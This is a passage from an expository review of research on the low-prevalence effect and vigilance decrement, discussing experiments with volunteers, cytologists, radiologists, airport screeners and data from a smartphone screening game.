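None of these changes was significant. Each row represents only 9 to 13 people, and a fall to 20% is modest, so the study could have missed a small shift. The differences between the rows are more striking. Novices who had just finished a low-prevalence block with feedback stayed strict throughout the next 360 images, even though half of the first 120 showed blast cells. The professionals were strict from the start, without any feedback in the experiment. They may have brought that standard from work, although the researchers did not know how common blast cells are there.

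Studies of face matching have given mixed results. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2021) summarise three in which people judged, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. Davis and colleagues found a shift towards a more liberal criterion when people did not know the prevalence, Papesh and colleagues found a small one, and Weatherford and colleagues found none. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe also mention a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback and did not shift without it.

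People may widen a category when its members become rare only if its edges are vague. Blue has no definite starting point, so a person can move the boundary without being plainly wrong, whereas two photographs either show the same person or do not. But signs of widening can appear even with sharply defined targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 volunteers who received feedback missed targets more often and gave up sooner when targets were rare. Among the 98 others, who received no feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search times, but false alarms rose when targets were rare.

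Cox suggests that people without feedback believe they are missing targets. If so, occasional guessing could explain why only false alarms changed. If volunteers answered "target" after 3% of their unsuccessful searches, false alarms would rise by about three percentage points, which is easy to detect when they are otherwise uncommon, but a miss rate of 20% would fall only to 19.4%.

The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback, as it did among Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers. They knew from the start how common tools would be, and tools are easy enough to recognise that they could also notice how few there were. The volunteers who turned virtual cubes also showed the effect without feedback. It is unclear why they did and Cox's volunteers did not, since both groups were looking for a T among Ls. The cube experiment went down to 10% prevalence, which may have made the rarity more obvious.

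### Work without feedback

Screeners and radiologists may be subject to the low-prevalence effect even though they seldom get feedback. People who have done a job for years know that targets are rare, and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe point out that this knowledge can produce the effect without feedback. The volunteers in the experiments without feedback mostly had to infer the prevalence for themselves in about an hour, so those experiments do not show that experienced searchers are safe from the effect.

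The experiments are more relevant when prevalence changes. A technologist who moves from a cancer ward to a general laboratory, or a screener on duty when smuggling suddenly increases, may keep using the old standard for a long time. In the blood-cell experiment, neither novices nor professionals adjusted without feedback. Announcing the new prevalence may help, but the firefighting experiment suggests that people do not always act on such announcements. For the same reason, if a course ends with a long run of realistic, low-prevalence cases and immediate feedback, trainees may start work with a strict standard that nothing later corrects.

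Workers usually get one-sided feedback. A colleague opens the bags that a screener stops and finds out whether they contain a weapon, but nobody opens the bags that the screener lets through. Screeners therefore hear about their false alarms but almost never about their misses, the opposite of the road-hazard group that heard only about misses. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers get similar feedback, because they often realise that they did not need to brake, and that this may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. If people adjust to the errors they hear about, this kind of feedback should make them less willing to report a target than complete feedback would. That prediction still needs a direct test, and Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback were unknown.

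## Watching for rare signals and losing attention

A person who expects nothing to happen may also stop paying attention. Psychologists began to study this in the 1940s, long before the experiments in which people searched for tools. During the Second World War, British aircrew patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

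### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simple simulation of radar watching. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the volunteer had to press a key. These double jumps, which researchers in this field would call signals, made up no more than about 1% of the pointer's movements. They were easy enough to see for anyone alert to them.

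When volunteers kept watch for up to two hours, their detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried ways of interrupting the decline, which Shalev summarises in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Some volunteers waited for a telephone message while they watched. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Warning volunteers to expect more signals during a danger period made no difference.

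This kind of watching differs from search. A double jump is over in a moment, whereas a searcher's image stays in view. The watcher usually responds only to signals, so they can't press a "no" key out of habit or end a search too early. The main danger is that their attention lapses when a signal appears. See describes a 1970 experiment in which people detected fewer than 25% of signals that lasted half a second, but nearly all of those that lasted four seconds or more. A short lapse should therefore do less harm in a search, if the searcher's attention returns before they answer.

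### How common the signals are

Despite these differences, rare signals affect watchers much as rare targets affect searchers. In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) tested five groups of volunteers for 40 minutes each. A row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and the volunteers looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows containing a signal was 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36%, depending on the group. Over 1,200 rows, the 2% group saw about 24 signals and the 36% group about 432.

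Groups that received more signals detected a larger share of them and raised more false alarms. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that signal probability changed the volunteers' criterion and not their sensitivity (d′). Later meta-analyses found the same for prevalence in visual search. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows that the same volunteers' d′ stayed level during the watch while their criterion became a little stricter, more so in the groups with rare signals.

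### What practice teaches people to expect

Watchers may form their first idea of how common signals are during practice. Colquhoun and Baddeley tested this in 1964 and again in 1967, in *Influence of signal probability during pretraining on vigilance decrement*. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which summarises these and similar experiments, people who had practised with frequent signals did better on the watch than people who had practised with rare ones, whether signals on the watch were frequent or rare.

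Practice can also create a decline in detection when attention has not changed. An experimenter who wants people to learn a task quickly will include plenty of signals in the practice session. Suppose a volunteer with a d′ of 2 practises with signals in 20% of events, and settles on a criterion at which she reports signals as often as they occur. She then detects 71% of them. If only 2% of events in the watch are signals, she will at first still detect 71%, with false alarms on about 7% of the other events. As she discovers how rare signals are, she becomes stricter. By the time her reports match the new rate, she detects only 40% and raises false alarms on about 1% of the other events, so her results would look like those of someone getting tired.

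*Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests this may be why many experiments have found a stricter criterion late in a watch. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, found some support for it. On the first three days of a listening task, volunteers detected fewer signals as the session went on. Their performance held steady on the fourth and fifth days, when they had had time to learn the true signal rate. When Reece made signals more common as a session went on, the criterion relaxed and the decline shrank. But each group had only four people, and five days of practice may have made the task easier. In another of Reece's experiments, people who found the signals easy to distinguish showed no decline.

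The effect of practice may also depend on the pace of the task. In *The event rate context in vigilance*, Krulewitz (1977) studied how signal probability in an initial phase affected later performance when events came slowly or quickly. Reviewers cite the work as evidence that the carry-over varies with pace.

In Mackworth's results, a half-hour break restored people's performance completely, even though it would not have made them forget how rare the signals were. Mistaken expectations therefore cannot explain everything he found, and something else had worn off during the first half hour and come back with rest.

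### Separating rarity from time on watch

"Signal rate" can mean the number of signals per hour or their share of all events, and only the share corresponds to prevalence. Reece describes a 1964 experiment by Jerison and Pickett in which volunteers had 15 signals to find in 80 minutes. They detected about 90% when other events came slowly and about 30% when they came several times faster. The number of signals was the same, but prevalence dropped from 3.7% to 0.6%, so either the pace or the rarity could have caused the extra misses. Later researchers held prevalence constant and still found that people detected fewer signals in a faster stream.

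Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, varied prevalence while measuring the decline. They asked 56 people to watch a stream of grey images, most of which lasted 0.8 seconds, and to respond when one lasted 1.2 seconds. Everyone did the task with targets at 10%, 15% and 20% of images. Detection declined over time, and the researchers describe this decline as robust to the changes in prevalence. Rarity and time on watch therefore seem to be at least partly separate causes of misses, although results from 10% to 20% may not hold at 1%.

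In this experiment, the criterion became stricter over time and sensitivity (d′) fell. Sensitivity was also higher when targets were more common, which Baddeley and Colquhoun had not found. The two tasks make different demands, since a watcher judging how long an image lasts must attend to it the whole time it is shown.

Researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity really declines during a watch. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions in which sensitivity fell by an average of 0.73 in standardised units. Many of those conditions may have had the problem of very low false-alarm rates, an objection Thomson, Besner and Smilek raised in 2016. They had people look for the names of four-legged animals in a series of words. For one group, they included an equal number of lures, which were animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to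 fall over time when they counted every word. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, which drew more false alarms, the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

### Watching moving scenes

A lifeguard has to keep watching a constantly moving scene. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) designed a laboratory version of this task with 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening out of step with one another. A target was a disc that stayed faint for longer than usual. Volunteers pressed the space bar when they noticed one and pointed to it with the mouse. They had to follow each disc over time because they couldn't identify a target at a single glance.

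Target events occurred with a probability of 25% for some volunteers and 75% for others, and the low-prevalence effect appeared, as it had with drifting shapes. However, drownings in a real pool are far rarer than the target events were in even the 25% group, so we can infer little from the experiment about the size of the effect there.

Paavola and Moore also tested an idea from lifeguarding: if people miss rare targets because they stop attending, an extra reason to keep watching might help. A red circle occasionally flashed somewhere in the display, and half of the volunteers had to report it. With this extra task, the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets shrank, but only because people missed more of the common ones. The task may have taken attention away from the discs, or lapses in attention may not have been the main problem.

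### What a lapse looks like in the data

Losing attention is different from becoming stricter, but the two can be hard to tell apart. The screener with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion detects 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless cases. If this person watches a continuous stream but spends 30% of the time thinking about something else and responding to nothing, detections fall to 59% and false alarms to 11%. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 1.4 and a c of 0.5, which suggests that the watcher has become both less able and stricter, even though they perform as well as before whenever they are paying attention.

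*The vigilance decrement* reports that a large set of data had appeared to show a fall in sensitivity, but when researchers reanalysed it with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead. Lapses are also common in realistic work. In a study described by See, 42 closed-circuit television operators watched a 90-minute surveillance video. About 23% lost concentration in the first half hour and 60% in the second.

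Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. According to See, the theory with the broadest support is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that monotony leads people to withdraw their effort without thinking, but *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance* (2005) disputes this. Either process could make a person's mind wander during a long search with few targets.

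### Asking searchers whether their minds had wandered

In a June 2026 study, Dewis and colleagues tried to find out how much of the low-prevalence effect mind wandering explains. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 pictures online. Each picture held 16 shapes, and the target was a T of a particular colour among Ls of many colours. The target appeared in 10% of the pictures for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33.

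After a quarter of the pictures, people reported on the computer whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. The researchers encouraged honest answers by pointing out that everyone's mind wanders. They gave no feedback on the search, so that people would not learn of a mistake and then blame it on mind wandering.

People showed the usual low-prevalence effect, missing a larger share of targets at 10% prevalence and giving up sooner on pictures without one. They also missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered, and this increase was larger in the low-prevalence group. That group also reported more mind wandering on pictures that contained a target.

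Dewis and colleagues then compared several statistical models of the answers. The table shows how well each model accounted for accuracy on pictures with a target. The middle column shows how many times more probable the data were under the best model than under each other model. The last column shows how much worse each model predicted answers, with the standard error of the difference in brackets.

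| What the model includes | Data more probable under the best model by | Loss in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mind wandering only (best model) | – | – |
| Both, with prevalence also changing the harm from mind wandering | 8.1 times | 0.3 (2.4) |
| Both, each with its own effect on accuracy | 9.6 times | 0.7 (1.9) |
| Prevalence acting only by increasing mind wandering | 9.9 times | 1.8 (1.0) |
| Prevalence only | over 1,000 times | over 90 |

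Mind wandering clearly matters, since the model without it did far worse. The case for leaving out prevalence is much weaker. In the last column, the top four models differ by less than two standard errors, so they predicted the answers about equally well. The leading models were also close together on accuracy and response times for pictures without a target.

In the best model, prevalence affects neither accuracy nor mind wandering. Taken literally, this means there was no low-prevalence effect, although the same experiment found one. The effect may be absent from the model because each person was given an individual baseline for accuracy. Each person saw only one level of prevalence, so lower baselines in the low-prevalence group could account for the difference between the groups.

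### Why mind wandering is unlikely to be the main cause

The estimates from the fullest model suggest a different conclusion from the comparison. In that model, prevalence had a clear effect of its own on accuracy (0.58 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.80), not much smaller than that of mind wandering (−0.72). As an invented example, suppose the coefficients are simple differences between conditions, and people at 50% prevalence miss 10% of targets when they are attentive. If their minds wander on 30% of trials, they miss 12.6% overall. Suppose mind wandering then rises to 40% of trials at 10% prevalence. That rise alone would increase misses only to 13.4%, while the direct effect of prevalence alone would increase them to about 20%. Under another common way of coding the variables, both increases would be larger, but the direct one would still be about four times the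 other.

People whose minds had wandered also raised more false alarms on pictures without a target. If distraction were the main reason people missed rare targets, false alarms should have become more common at 10% prevalence, but they became less common.

Mind wandering also slightly lengthened the time people took to give a correct "no", whereas low prevalence shortened it. By the published estimates, the effect of prevalence was about five times as large. More mind wandering therefore cannot explain why people give up sooner when targets are rare.

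Godwin's experiment with Ts of two colours also suggests that wandering attention doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. The volunteers' minds should have wandered equally often whichever colour the T was, yet they missed Ts in the rare colour more often.

The reports of mind wandering also have weaknesses. People gave them after answering, when they might already have suspected a mistake. The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering on pictures with a target but not clearly more on pictures without one. This is odd, because people whose minds are drifting cannot know what the next picture will contain, so what happened during the search may have influenced the reports. People also used the same two keys to say whether there was a target and whether their minds had wandered, and the key for "no target" also meant "thinking about the search". Someone in the habit of pressing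 that key could have reported being attentive when they were not, which would hide some mind wandering in the low-prevalence group.

Because the researchers measured mind wandering without controlling it, they also cannot rule out a common cause, such as tiredness, that might make a person both daydream more and search less carefully. At 10% prevalence, the question followed only about 35 of each person's 142 targets, so the researchers had few chances to observe someone missing a rare target while their mind was wandering.

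Dewis and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They don't conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because the leading models were so close and because this explanation would be hard to reconcile with two decades of research. They think low prevalence most likely makes minds wander more, which causes some of the misses, and also has a direct effect. They suspect that their experiment underestimates the role of mind wandering, because asking people about their attention every few pictures may have brought it back to the task. They propose repeating the experiment with and without the questions, and using eye tracking or physiological measures to detect lapses without asking.

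## Whether trained professionals show the effect

Most of the searchers in these experiments were students or online volunteers who had learned the task that day and faced no consequences for missing a target. Cytologists and radiologists have years of practice and know that a miss can be fatal. They might therefore search every image with equal care, or they might show the effect too, because they have also learned from experience that targets are rare.

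### Cytologists

In 2011, Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and three colleagues tested two groups of cytologists who screened for cervical cancer, one in Boston and one in South Wales. The cytologists viewed microscope photographs of cells. Abnormal cells appeared in half of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. The Boston group rated each photograph on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, and the Welsh group also marked where the abnormality was.

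| Group | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 2% or 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

The groups saw different photographs, so the higher miss rates in South Wales do not mean its cytologists were worse. If sensitivity (d′) stayed the same, the criterion (c) rose by about 0.4 in both groups. The criterion rose by about 0.8 among Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers when the prevalence of tools fell from 50% to 2%. The experts may have shifted their criterion less, but looking for tools and judging cells are too different for a firm comparison.

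Prevalence is even lower in professional practice. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) puts it at about 0.3% in cervical screening. Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, should make serious abnormalities rarer still. But many screening programmes now test for the virus first and send cytologists only the slides of infected women, who are more likely to have abnormal cells. In several experiments, cytologists reported more abnormalities when they knew that a woman had the virus. Some of the additional reports could be real disease and others harmless changes. *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and Denton, 2022) examines how cytologists read slides in an English pilot of the new system.

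### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

The cytologists knew they were in an experiment. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe wanted to know how radiologists perform when they think they are reading an ordinary patient's mammogram. At a large teaching hospital, fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience agreed to let the team hide test cases in their work.

Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 from women who had remained free of it for at least two years. Radiologists had originally missed some of the cancers, but Birdwell could see them in retrospect. Over nine months, the team gave the 100 cases invented names and record numbers and slipped them into the batches that the radiologists were reading. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, who learned that it was a test only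 when trying to file an abnormal report. No radiologist said they had recognised a test case as out of place.

Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time half of the cases showed cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
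| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The laboratory figures exclude cases that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic, but including them did not change the pattern. The pattern also held when Evans and colleagues counted only the 41% of clinic readings by the six radiologists who took part in both settings.

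In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The cancers were therefore visible to a radiologist, but this does not prove that rarity caused the misses. Even at the same prevalence, at least one of six other radiologists would probably find a cancer that one radiologist overlooked. The difference between the overall miss rates is better evidence that rarity matters.

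The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake. However, a false alarm in the clinic means calling a healthy woman back for more tests, while one in the laboratory has no consequences. That difference alone might lead radiologists to report more doubtful shadows in the laboratory, and so miss fewer cancers there, whatever the prevalence.

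The earlier paper *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found a difference in the other direction. Radiologists interpreting the same mammograms in both settings performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035). If laboratories generally make radiologists perform worse, the 2013 experiment may have underestimated the effect of prevalence. But overall performance combines misses and false alarms, so this result does not show whether the radiologists were more willing to report a doubtful shadow in the laboratory.

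Wolfe later suggested that low prevalence might account for about half of the cancers radiologists miss in screening. That estimate assumes prevalence caused the whole difference between clinic and laboratory, so it is better read as a reason for further research than as a measurement.

### Why there are so few field studies

Evans and colleagues explain why they could not run a cleaner experiment that changed only prevalence. If they had raised prevalence in the clinic even to 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. They also could not reproduce the clinic's prevalence in a laboratory, because each radiologist would have had to read 5,000 mammograms to see 50 cancers at 1% prevalence. That would take 150 hours at the pace of the laboratory session.

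Hiding cases in real work avoids that problem but provides little information about each person. The radiologists had an average of only three or four hidden cancers each, so the researchers had to treat the whole practice as a single reader. Data from airport checkpoints suggest that measuring one screener's performance reliably takes about 100 fictitious threat images. The team also had to create a false medical record for every hidden case and keep it out of the official reports.

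Evans and colleagues propose one way to separate the effect of prevalence from that of setting. Women with a suspicious mammogram return for a second examination, and cancer is much more common among them. Researchers could hide some test cases in ordinary screening and others at this later stage. Radiologists would believe that every patient was real, although at the later stage they would also know that a colleague had found something suspicious.

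### Newly trained airport screeners

In 2013 Wolfe and three colleagues tested 125 airport screeners as part of the evaluation at the end of their training. The screeners searched simulated bags, first with threats in no more than 5% of them and no feedback, then with threats in half of them and feedback after each bag. They missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare.

The screeners knew they were being assessed and had good reason to do their best, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. But they saw the high-prevalence bags after several blocks of practice, and received feedback only on those bags. Either could have helped them find more threats. These differences might also explain why their sensitivity (d′) was lower when threats were rare, which most studies of volunteers have not found. The screeners had only just finished training, so we cannot tell from these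 results how a screener with ten years of experience would perform.

### How accuracy can stay the same while misses rise

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues had fourteen readers examine chest X-rays in a laboratory and varied the prevalence of abnormalities from 2% to 28%. Prevalence had no significant effect on the readers' accuracy, which seemed to show that radiologists were immune to the low-prevalence effect.

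The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a reader's hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. To draw the curve, researchers ask readers to rate how confident they are that each image is abnormal. The area under it is the chance that a reader gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen abnormal image than to a randomly chosen normal one.

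The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose a radiologist rates eight women from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer and calls back everyone above 50. When cancer becomes rare, the radiologist lowers every rating by 10.

| Condition | Ratings of women with cancer | Ratings of women without cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer common | 80, 65, 55, 40 | 58, 30, 25, 20 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
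| Cancer rare | 70, 55, 45, 30 | 48, 20, 15, 10 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

There are 16 ways to pair a woman who has cancer with one who does not. In both rows, the woman with cancer has the higher rating in 14 of these pairs, so the area is 14/16, or 88%. The radiologist ranks the women equally well in both conditions but misses twice as many cancers when cancer is rare.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) later went back to their own data, in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, to check whether prevalence had affected the readers' confidence. Evans and colleagues report that it had, in a way consistent with a shift in the criterion.

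The two results can therefore both be correct, but the mammography figures do not quite match a pure criterion shift. By the usual formulas, c rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, while d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, which would reduce the area under the curve from about 90% to 83%. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms in the clinic should have fallen to about five among the 50 women without cancer (10%), but the radiologists raised ten. With such small numbers, the discrepancy could be due to chance. Alternatively, the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, which would reduce the area because a radiologist who never looks at a tumour will give the image too low a rating.

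### What radiologists do when they expect more disease

Researchers can avoid the shortage of cancers by changing what radiologists expect rather than the images. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups and gave them all the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The radiologists were equally accurate, as measured by the ROC curve, whatever prevalence the researchers had led them to expect. But when they expected more abnormalities, they looked at the images for longer and fixated on more places.

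*Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior* found a similar result using eye tracking. When radiologists expected higher prevalence, all three groups looked at normal images for longer and made more fixations on them. On abnormal images, only one group looked for significantly longer and only two made more fixations. We would expect this pattern if the quitting threshold had risen, because the threshold matters most when there is nothing to find. Confidence that normal images were abnormal also increased, but the increase was significant in only one group (p = 0.038).

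Expecting more disease can also produce false alarms. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists looked for signs of cancer in the same 47 chest X-rays, and the patients' clinical histories influenced how much disease they expected. Those who expected more disease reported more abnormalities that were not there.

These experiments show that experts respond to expected prevalence, but they provide little evidence about how many cancers experts miss when cancer is rare. Half of the images in Reed's experiment were abnormal, so even radiologists who expected few abnormalities soon saw many. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues studied expected prevalence using videos of the inside of the bowel. They noted that a 2011 review had found only three experimental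 studies in medical imaging, and that the relation between expected prevalence and accuracy remained unclear.

### Serious and harmless lesions

Radiologists may also resist the effect when a rare target is dangerous. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) compared ten radiologists with ten novices, who each searched 2,000 lung images, shown for at most a second each. Bullae, air pockets that radiologists often don't bother to report, appeared in 40% of the images. Ground-glass nodules, which can be early cancers, appeared in 8%, and obvious cancers in 2%.

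| Group | Bullae missed (40% prevalence) | Nodules missed (8%) | Cancers missed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Radiologists | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The novices tended to show the usual effect, but the differences between lesions were not significant. The radiologists missed significantly more of the common, harmless bullae than of either serious lesion. The novices looked at the same kinds of lesion and did not find more of the cancers, so the cancers were not simply easier to see. Nakashima and colleagues think the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are serious protected them from the effect. Their habit of ignoring bullae at work probably also contributed.

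The experiment is weak evidence that radiologists avoid the effect in screening. Half of the images contained a lesion, so the radiologists had no reason to expect any given image to be empty. The researchers also made the lesions easy to tell from blood vessels so that novices could do the task. The ten radiologists together missed only about six of 400 cancers, which leaves little room for prevalence to make a difference.

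### What practice changes

The novices in the lung experiment became better at recognising healthy tissue. Their false-alarm rate fell from 9% in the first 500 images to 2% in the last 500, but their miss rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The radiologists raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of healthy images from the start. They also had higher sensitivity (d′) than the novices, even after the novices had practised on 1,500 images.

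Professional searchers may also be more patient. Duke University (2013) reported that trained airport screeners searched more carefully and much more slowly in laboratory tests than students and other members of the public. A small drop in the quitting threshold does less harm to the accuracy of someone who searches slowly by habit. But the tests compared groups, so they cannot show whether training made the screeners careful or careful people become screeners.

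Experience does not seem to stop the criterion from shifting with prevalence. The cytologists' misses, the change in confidence among Gur's readers, and the answers of the medical professionals who classified blood cells with feedback all suggest such a shift. Those medical professionals shifted less than novices, but the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. That result does not prove that the two groups shift equally, particularly because there are so few studies of professionals.

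The shift may nevertheless arise differently in experts. Trueblood (2019) analysed decisions about blood cells with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy walk between two boundaries. Prevalence changed the criterion in both novices and experts, but not their ability to tell the cells apart. In the model, this shift came from a bias towards one answer in novices and from a bias in how the cells were perceived in experts. If so, an expert may miss a rare abnormal cell because it looked more normal to them, rather than because they overruled a suspicion.

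## Rare kinds of target among common ones

In most of the experiments so far, targets as a whole were rare. Screeners and radiologists also look for many kinds of target at once, and some kinds are much rarer than others. An airport screener may find water bottles every day and never see a bomb, and someone who checks automated decisions may see one kind of error often and another almost never. Overall prevalence is the share of cases that contain any target, and item prevalence is the share that contain one particular kind. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, note that researchers have used "prevalence" for both, and that some call item prevalence "frequency".

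Suppose 500 of 1,000 bags hold something forbidden, and one of those 500 holds dynamite. The overall prevalence is 50%, but the item prevalence of dynamite is 0.1%. A screener who finds everything except the dynamite has a miss rate of 0.2% and looks almost perfect. A manager would have to count misses separately for each kind of target to notice the problem.

The two kinds of rarity can also occur together. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) gives an example from mammography. About 1 in 200 mammograms shows cancer, and fewer than 1 in 2,000 show architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer.

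### A game with 78 forbidden items

Laboratories can't easily study targets this rare. At 0.1% prevalence, a volunteer has to search 20,000 pictures to encounter 20 targets. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took about 80 minutes to search 1,400 pictures, so 20,000 would take about 19 hours at the same pace. Even then, 20 targets would give only a rough miss rate. An experimenter could divide the pictures among 20 people, but each would encounter only about one target.

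Mitroff and Biggs instead used Airport Scanner, a smartphone game made by Kedlin. Players watch simulated X-ray images of bags move along a conveyor belt and tap any forbidden items. A bag can hold up to 20 permitted items and up to three forbidden ones, and the items overlap as they would in a real X-ray. *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information*, a later study of the game, explains that players can swipe a harmless bag along the belt to earn bonus points and that they receive feedback after every bag.

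Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that the researchers used data on more than 20 million bags that players searched between December 2012 and March 2013. iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening* reports that they focused on "elite" players, who had already encountered all 78 forbidden items. About half of the bags held a forbidden item, so players had no reason to expect any given bag to be harmless.

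Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. Thirty of the 78 items each appeared in less than 0.15% of bags, and players found these only 27% of the time. Chance cannot explain such a large gap, because an item with a prevalence of 0.1% would appear about 20,000 times in 20 million bags, and about 2,000 times even if only a tenth of the bags came from elite players. Mitroff said the team had also repeated the result several times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

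Detection followed a logarithmic curve:

detection rate = a + b × log₁₀(item prevalence)

On such a curve, every halving of prevalence lowers the detection rate by the same number of percentage points. In an invented example, suppose players find 90% of items at 1% prevalence and b is 60 points. They would find 72% at 0.5%, 54% at 0.25% and 36% at 0.125%. The last halving lowers the detection rate as much as the first, although it removes only about one appearance per 1,000 bags, compared with five for the first.

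The curve accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates (adjusted R² = .92), but it cannot hold at every prevalence. With the invented numbers, the detection rate would reach zero at a prevalence of about 0.03% and pass 100% at about 1.5%. Extending the curve to real bombs, which are far rarer in luggage than any item in the game, would therefore be a mistake.

### Other reasons players might miss the rare items

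Kedlin decided how often each item appeared and what it looked like. If the designers made small or inconspicuous items rare, players might have missed those items even if they had been common. The close fit of the curve does not rule this out, because any difference in visibility that goes along with frequency would also shape the curve. It does suggest that other differences in visibility mattered little. Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff (2014), in *Rare, but obviously there*, later studied frequency together with salience, or how much an item stands out.

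Kedlin could test the role of frequency directly by swapping which items are common and which are rare for half of its players. The game would provide plenty of data. Cox, Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues drew on about 3.8 billion trials from 15.7 million users in *A high fidelity quantification of the time course of learning consolidation*.

Some players may also not have known the rare items well. An item with a prevalence of 0.15% appears about once in 670 bags, and a player could reach the elite rank after 618 bags. Most elite players had searched far more than that, but a new one might have seen a particular item only once or twice. A player who has forgotten that an object is forbidden will not flag it, however carefully they search.

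This is a different failure from giving up too soon or demanding too much evidence. Rarity is part of the cause, because players learn the items by seeing them, but a short lesson with pictures might fix the problem without making the items more common. Researchers could tell the failures apart by showing players one object at a time and asking whether it is forbidden. If players recognised the rare items on their own but missed them in bags, the problem would be in the search.

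People who choose to play the game and reach its top rank are probably keener and more practised than the average person. That alone cannot explain why they found common items more often than rare ones, because the same players searched for both, but it could affect the size of the gap.

The low stakes are more of a concern. A player who misses dynamite loses only points, and the bonus for swiping harmless bags encourages haste. Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested the effect of rewards by having online volunteers search for three possible targets of unequal prevalence. When rarer targets earned more points, volunteers found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Rare targets were still harder to find than common ones, but the points earned only entries to a £25 lottery, so the experiment does not show what larger stakes would do. The radiologists in the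 lung experiment, who seldom missed the rare cancers, also seem to have prioritized a target they knew was serious. The 27% detection rate in the game is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals find rare weapons.

### Changing which kind is rare

In a laboratory, researchers can make the same objects common for some volunteers and rare for others, and they can add common targets to a search for rare ones. If people miss rare targets because they get into the habit of pressing "no", or because they expect no bag to contain a target, adding common targets should help them find the rare ones.

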